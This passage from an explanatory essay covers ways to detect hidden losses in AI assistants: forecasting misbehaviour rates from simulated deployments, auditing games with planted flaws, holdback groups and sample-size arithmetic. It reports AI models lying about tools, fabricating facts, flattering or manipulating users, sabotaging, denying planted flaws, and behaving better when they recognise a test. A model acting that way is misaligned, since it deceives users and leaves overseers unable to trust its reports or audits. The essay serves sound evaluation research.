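3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any new kinds to the list.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind on the list and have a model grade the replies. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

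If a user showed the old model a flawed business plan, the new model answers the same message, and a grader could check whether it points out the flaw. OpenAI tracked 20 categories, but neither flattery nor candour is among them. The nearest is reinforcing a user's delusional beliefs. Eleven of the categories are forbidden or harmful content, such as hateful replies. The other nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

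The study uses about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For the earlier releases, the team made its forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered them on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found two errors in its registered figures, and correcting them made its method look worse.

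### How good the forecasts were

Across nine categories of forbidden content, OpenAI compared the simulation with one of its standard tests, which uses "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

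The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Four of the 20 categories show how widely its accuracy varied:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all categories and three releases, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

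The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this forecaster, and the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation's predictions were more accurate than the forecaster's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is most useful for categories whose rates change, which is where a developer most needs a warning, but nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. OpenAI published this failure, which is what the seventh part of the design requires.

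The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The simulated rate was still far too low, so the main cause was the simulated environment rather than the use of older conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the problem came from a difference between its test software and the software that serves ChatGPT, and has since fixed that difference.

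Calculator hacking is also the study's only evidence that the search can find something new. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later ran the search on a simulation of that release, the search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch. But this evidence is retrospective and covers only one fairly common behaviour.

### What the simulation leaves out

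The simulated model writes a single reply, so the method can't show how a user and an assistant change each other over weeks. The sample leaves out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. People may also bring different problems to a more capable model. Even for one model, rates drifted from week to week, and in the typical category this drift was larger than the difference between successive releases.

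The study also makes the wrong comparison for testing the claim about proxies, because successive releases differ in more than optimization strength. A developer could instead give the same conversation openings to a tuned assistant and its untuned control, so that differences between users couldn't explain a difference in candour.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

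### Planting flaws for auditors to find

After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. This is reassuring only if the search would have found a new kind had one been present. The team had to assume that its search never misses any kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

Researchers can test such an assumption by training a known flaw into a model and having auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed these "auditing games" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model with a hidden goal related to reward hacking. Three of four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

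People can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings. A second agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person then had to read the many conversations it marked as suspicious.

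AuditBench extends this to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model, using two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model to deny it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has the model continue many varied text fragments outside the chat format.

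The agent's success rate varied widely between flaws. It reliably found flattery by chatting, because the model flattered everyone. It rarely found a model that gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. With a tool that makes the target model write the user's next message, the agent caught this flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The assistants that learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation had a similar flaw, so a search that relies on typical conversations could easily miss it.

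The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, its success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, and on the hardest group most of the extra tools made the agent do worse than chat alone. Some tools distracted the agent with false leads, and it misread the right evidence from others. For example, when summaries described a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

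These rates can be used to calculate how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of having an unexpected flaw, and the audit raises no false alarms. If the audit finds 22% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance only to 44%. If it finds 58%, the chance falls to 30%. The rates can also correct a count. Seven confirmed losses, from a search that finds 58% of planted flaws, suggest about 12 in total. This is one way to estimate the share of losses that never come to light, which can't be worked out from the dates of known cases.

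A fair test also needs models with nothing planted in them, to measure how often auditors wrongly flag a benign model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the benign ones. This is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The saboteurs were also easy to detect because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing.

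The corrections above work only if planted flaws resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves traces that may make that behaviour easier to find than a flaw that emerges diffusely. But they also trained their models to deny the flaw, which may make it harder to find. No company trains its assistant to deny that it has become less candid, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

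### Rewarded and unrewarded care

Medicine offers a model for choosing which qualities to measure without relying on complaints. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (BMJ, 2011), Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues studied the 2004 payment scheme for British family doctors. They started with 428 published indicators of good care and dropped those that couldn't be measured from the practices' records, as well as those for which the medical evidence or the way of recording had changed substantially. This left 23 indicators that the scheme paid for and 19 that it didn't.

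Using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices, they extended each indicator's trend from the three years before the scheme and compared it with what happened. "Measurement" means checks such as taking blood pressure. The figures are percentage points above or below trend:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for, measurement | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid for, prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
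| Not paid for, measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Not paid for, prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, neither kind of unpaid care differed significantly from its earlier trend. By the third year both were below trend, and the shortfall was clear for measurement. Unpaid care was still improving (measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years), but more slowly than before, so a team that looked only for falling numbers would have missed the problem.

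In their 2025 review, Ho and colleagues took their figures for unpaid care from this same study, so the two don't confirm each other. They found that the gains in paid care faded too. Across all the studies they combined, the median gain against trend was 6.1 points after one year and 0.7 after three, so a one-year study would have overstated the scheme's benefit.

Doran and colleagues measured in retrospect the care that the scheme didn't pay for, which shows that "only prospective measurement" is slightly too strong. They could do this because practices had been recording that care all along. But they couldn't create a control group afterwards, since the scheme began everywhere in the country at once. They tested their method on the three years before the payments started, using the first two to predict the third, and the errors were small. They couldn't check, though, whether the old trends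 would have continued for three more years. A company that tunes an assistant can avoid this problem by keeping an untuned version for comparison.

### Holding some users back

Online experiments offer a model for the follow-up. An ordinary A/B test at a large technology company runs for one or two weeks, according to *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025). The effect of a change may differ later, because the novelty wears off or users learn new habits. For example, someone who receives only praise for his plans might enjoy it for a week but stop asking for advice after three months.

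The company can make the longer comparison with a holdback group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version for several months after the new one launches. During that time, the company goes on comparing them with the users on the new version.

A holdback group also prevents the baseline from resetting at every launch. The assistant that lost 3 points of candour in each of five updates passed its test every time. If some users had stayed on the version from before the first update, comparing them with everyone else would show the whole 15-point loss. The comparison wouldn't show which update caused the loss, or whether the cause was stronger tuning or another change. To test the tuning itself, the company would have to give the held-back users a version with every other change but without the thumbs-up signal.

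The company also has to keep an old model running, and it shouldn't withhold an urgent safety fix from anyone for the sake of an experiment. Companies would rather use quick measurements, but in more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system, Zito and colleagues found that the metrics that showed an effect most readily tended to track the long-term result least well. Long-term effects are also hard to measure precisely. In Provenzano's archive of 262 experiments, only about a tenth of the variation in measured long-term effects reflected real differences between the changes the company had tried, and the rest was sampling error. A holdback group therefore has to be large as well as long-running.

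### How many replies it takes

The required sample depends on whether the team wants to see a behaviour at all or to show that it has become more common. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, and replies are independent, the chance of missing it in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the team needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a behaviour that occurs in 1 reply in 10,000, this is about 30,000 replies, assuming that whoever reads them recognizes every occurrence. A reader who notices one occurrence in five would need 150,000.

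Showing a rise takes more. OpenAI's figure of 175% for the word "goblin" means that its use became 2.75 times as common. Assume that the word appeared in 1 reply in 10,000 before and 2.75 afterwards. For two groups of equal size, the number of replies needed in each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 96,000 replies per group, which would contain about 10 goblins in one group and 26 in the other. (With counts this small the formula is slightly optimistic.)

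This works if the team already suspects goblins. A team that doesn't might count 1,000 different words, and at the 5% level chance alone would then produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so that each word has to pass at the 0.005% level. That raises z₁ to 4.06:

| Aim | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| See a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once | 30,000 |
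| Detect the rise in one word chosen in advance | 96,000 per group |
| Detect it while testing 1,000 words | 294,000 per group |
| Detect it while testing a million words | 485,000 per group |

Testing a thousand times as many words takes only about three times as many replies, so a broad search takes little more work than a narrow one for anything that software can count exactly. Qualities that need judgement are harder to search for, because even an accurate grader can raise more false alarms than there are real cases when the behaviour is so rare.

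The replies should also come from different users, because one person's conversations resemble each other. With ten replies per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each reply provides about half as much information as an independent one. Collecting 294,000 replies at one per user would require a holdback group of 294,000 people, which is less than 0.04% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. A small company may not have that many users.

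OpenAI set a stricter standard for its search of GPT-5.4's conversations. It wanted to see each new kind of misbehaviour at least ten times, and it accepted a 5% chance of falling short on any of up to ten new kinds. Each kind could then have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With 700,000 conversations, a behaviour meets this standard only if it occurs at least once in about 35,000 conversations, which is 20 times on average. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would most likely not appear at all.

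### What it would cost

At a hypothetical price of 2 cents to generate and grade a reply, two groups of 294,000 replies would cost about $12,000. Training is the larger expense, because every control must be trained separately and each version needs several runs. A company could save money by running the full study on a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the large one. It could also repeat only the last stage of training, in which it adds the thumbs-up signal.

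The simulated conversations and the planted flaws come before the launch and the follow-up comes after it, so the company can release the product without waiting a year. But it has to accept that the study may find a loss in an assistant that millions of people already use.

### Qualities nobody lists

Critics can object that even this design measures only what somebody thought of. The open-ended search reduces the problem, and planted flaws give a rough idea of how much the search misses. But researchers can plant only flaws they can describe, so planted flaws can't represent losses that no one would recognize even when looking straight at them, if such losses exist. The design therefore can't show that nothing else went wrong, but it can support a claim such as "we find about half of the flaws of these kinds, and we found two", which is much more than a list of incidents can support.

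### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. For the simulated deployment, the share classified as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations, because the messages came from real users.

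A control doesn't remove this problem. If the tuned assistant has learned to recognize tests and the untuned one hasn't, the tuned one will look better than it is. Agents that use tools are the hardest to fool, because testers have to imitate the files and websites they work with. In an experiment with records of OpenAI's own staff using its coding agent, a second model simulated the tools. A judge that had to pick the real record from a pair initially chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model could see the original conversation, the code and examples of past tool responses. A holdback group avoids the problem because its users are real.

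### Measures that become targets

The last objection is that Goodhart's law applies to the study's own measures. If the company trains its assistant on a measure of candour, the assistant may learn to give answers that the grader scores highly instead of candid ones.

In AuditBench, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws in models, and many of the models readily admitted to them when asked. The researchers then edited the confessions out of those conversations and trained the models on the edited versions. Confessions became much rarer, but all the models still had their flaws. A developer who used the confession rate to find hidden flaws would have concluded that most of the flaws were gone.

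The usual remedy is to keep some measures out of training. They must also stay out of the decision about which version to release, since picking the highest scorer is a form of optimization too. When a reserved measure shows a loss of candour, the company will want to repair it, and the most direct way is to train on that measure. The measure is then no longer an independent check, so the company needs another way to tell whether the repair worked, such as having people grade a fresh sample of replies without knowing which version produced them.
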